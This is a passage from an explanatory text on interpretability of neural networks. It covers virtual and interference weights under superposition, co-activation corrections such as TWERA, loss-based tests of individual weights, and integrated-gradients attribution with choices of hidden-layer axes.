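The bracket is also the same for every text, whereas a gradient taken through the original MLP changes from text to text. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore learn about a feature without running the model. For one feature in GPT2-small, they multiplied its input direction by the vector for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish surnames.

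*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls the bracket a virtual weight and compares it to the weight between two neurons in a classic MLP. The paper also extends it to features that write to several later layers. Strictly, these weights describe the replacement model, not the original. The paper's largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. Even if the two matched perfectly on the training data, they could respond differently to other inputs, as could the networks that read matching thermometers.

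### Directions that overlap

Here "orthogonal" describes two directions in the residual stream, not two columns of data as it did earlier. Models appear to store more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and three features write to it:

- chess writes (1, 0)
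- cooking writes (0, 1)
- surnames writes (0.6, 0.8)

Two dimensions can hold only two directions at right angles, so the third has to overlap with at least one of them. A later feature that should respond to chess reads the direction (1, 0). Its virtual weights are 1 from chess, 0 from cooking and 0.6 from surnames. The weight from surnames is nonzero only because the directions for chess and surnames overlap.

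The model can still work correctly despite this. If the later feature has a bias of −0.6, surnames alone give it a total of 0 and it stays off, while chess alone gives it 0.4. Someone who read only the weights would still conclude that surnames are more than half as important to the later feature as chess.

Anthropic's researchers call such connections interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens for connected pairs that were active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They treat this as suggestive, because the text they checked could have missed rare cases in which the connection matters.

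### Weighting by co-activation

Their correction multiplies each virtual weight V by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. They give two versions, where aᵢ is the value of the earlier feature and aⱼ that of the later one:

- expected residual attribution (ERA) = V · mean of (aᵢ, counted only when aⱼ is above zero)
- target-weighted ERA (TWERA) = V · mean of (aᵢaⱼ) / mean of aⱼ

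The first score, ERA, is the older gradient times input score for a single connection, averaged over the data, because the condition "counted only when aⱼ is above zero" is the slope of a ReLU. Mak and Blanning made a similar correction in 1998 when they put the average slope back into the path weights.

TWERA resembles the product of weight and pattern, since the mean of aᵢaⱼ is the covariance of source and target without the means subtracted. Like including the input covariance in a score, it adds data to a weights-only formula. But multiplying by the whole covariance matrix assigns importance to inputs that the network ignores, while TWERA keeps a weight of zero at zero.

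If chess and surnames never occur together, both versions reduce the 0.6 to zero, but writing about chess is full of surnames. Suppose each feature is active on 10% of tokens, always with a value of 1, and both are active on 5%. The later feature then has a value of 1.0 when both are active and 0.4 when only chess is. The TWERA for surnames is 0.6 · 0.05/0.07 = 0.43, against 1 for chess. Surnames do raise the later feature on the tokens where both are active, but the score doesn't measure whether this helps the model.

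The correction fails in the opposite way for inhibition. A feature for Chess Records, the music label, might have a weight of −2 into the later feature. The later feature is off whenever the Chess Records feature is active, so the mean of aᵢaⱼ is zero and so is the score, even though this connection stops the later feature from activating by mistake. The product of weight and pattern is zero for a suppressor for much the same reason.

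Ameisen and colleagues report that, for a feature that makes the model name a game, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as ultimate frisbee. But many extremely small virtual weights received high scores, so much of the ranking was due to co-activation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA scores depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation, which limits TWERA's use as a weight-based method.

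Raw virtual weights were easier to interpret when Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Most of the weights between those features made sense.

### When the overlap is useful

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that when features are correlated, removing the overlap between them does not always improve the model. Calling all overlap interference assumes that it does.

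In the simplest case, two features always have equal values, and the network must store both in a single number, h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Dividing h by √2 recovers each as ½f₁ + ½f₂. If both are 1, each recovered value is exactly right, although half of it comes from the other feature. If f₁ ever occurs alone, the network recovers ½ for both.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on networks that compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so "December" helped to recover "Christmas". Related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but weight decay strengthened them again. Weight decay favors shared directions because they need smaller weights, and it splits the credit evenly between matching thermometers for the same reason.

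A large weight between correlated features may therefore contribute to the model's computation, but neither its size nor the co-activation of the two features is enough to show whether it does.

### Testing each weight against the loss

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, define an interference weight more directly, as one whose removal does not increase the model's loss. They also consider defining interference as the difference from the weights an uncompressed model would have. They could test every weight in a small network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they retrained the network from another random start, the useful weights were large both times, while the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated.

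Weight size separated the two groups fairly well in that network. In a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the groups overlapped, so discarding small weights would have removed some useful ones. The note calls its results very preliminary.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, took the test to a model trained on real text. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gave 331 million. They measured two things about a weight:

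- Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove it.
- Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far removing it shifts the predicted probabilities, for better or worse.

For a weight w that leads straight to an output token, effectiveness is

½ · w² · mean of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the value of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. This is again a weight multiplied by a statistic of the data.

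In the clearest case of interference, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other routes suppress "utions" strongly enough to keep p close to zero, so this weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The small effect it does have is harmful. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. Those of a feature for Chinese text correctly pointed to pieces of Chinese characters.

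Another feature, active on line breaks in computer code, shows the older problem that large weights can have little net effect. Its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text, but position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weights with the most effect are negative and keep the feature inactive on spaces and tabs. TWERA would tend to miss these, but Turner and colleagues detect them by recomputing the feature's value without each weight.

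Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range included both helpful and harmful ones, so effectiveness did not cleanly separate the two.

More disappointingly, many useful weights remained. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half had a positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 99% of the total helpfulness would take 13.6% of the virtual weights, or about 45 million, which is 15 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping 90% would take 2.4%, almost three times the parameter count. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they may be wrong when many are removed together.

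They doubt that a better score would help much, and suspect that the model needs to be described with different features. The current features can split one concept into near-copies. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes training transcoders to have few connections, but one feature for capitalised words after "of" still had 169 incoming connections, most of them from features for "of" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues found the same splitting in twelve prompts that their model completed with "during". No single feature was active for all twelve. They group such features by hand, which brings back the question of how to choose the groups.

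### Coordinates for a hidden layer

A dataset's inputs are named quantities, such as age and blood pressure, but an analyst can describe a hidden layer's vector of values along axes other than the network's own. Attributions depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two hidden values are 3 and 1, and a unit in the next layer adds them to get 4. Gradient times input attributes 3 to the first value and 1 to the second. If the analyst instead describes the same values by their sum and difference, the method attributes all 4 to the sum and nothing to the difference.

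*Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method* (Apollo Research, 2024) argues that integrated gradients is the consistent choice for attribution between hidden layers. It starts from four axioms. Completeness, sensitivity and linearity are the same as for input scores, and the fourth requires that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Friedman had already shown that the only methods satisfying all four are those that add up gradients along paths from the baseline to the actual values, and weighted averages of such methods. The paths may bend, as long as no coordinate reverses direction.

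The fifth axiom requires that if an analyst rotates the axes so that the whole activation vector lies along one of them, that axis gets all the credit, since every other coordinate is zero. A straight path from a baseline of zero satisfies this because it stays on the axis. A bent path leaves the axis, and for some functions it credits a coordinate that is zero at both ends. The proof uses a function for which no path can give that coordinate a negative score, so averaging several bent paths can't cancel the error, and only the straight path satisfies the axiom.

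The argument depends on accepting the axioms, and one commenter on the post rejected the requirement that attributions add up. The argument also doesn't settle which baseline to use. Zero is awkward for sigmoids, which turn 0 into 0.5, and average activations have a similar problem, because a layer's average output usually differs from its output for the average input. More importantly, the axioms determine the attribution method but not the axes to use. Rotating the axes to fit each case would make every activation vector its own feature, which the post's defenders call "clearly nonsense".

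Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to choose the axes using both the data and the gradients. They first whitened each layer's activations. This leaves the rotation open, so they used the gradients to the next layer to pick one, hoping that each component would affect only a few others. They then measured the connections with integrated gradients.

This method worked on small MLPs that classify images. With only 25 connections between each pair of layers, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction in each layer carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, and setting its value to the average for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. On GPT2-small, however, the new axes were no easier to interpret than principal components and allowed only slightly more connections to be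 removed. The method also allows no more features than dimensions, so it would miss features stored in superposition.

Work on better units continues. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) factorises a trained model's weights into sparse pieces without training a transcoder first. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It also describes some transcoder features that combine several neurons with mixed meanings into a cleaner concept, on a prompt that the model completes with "red".
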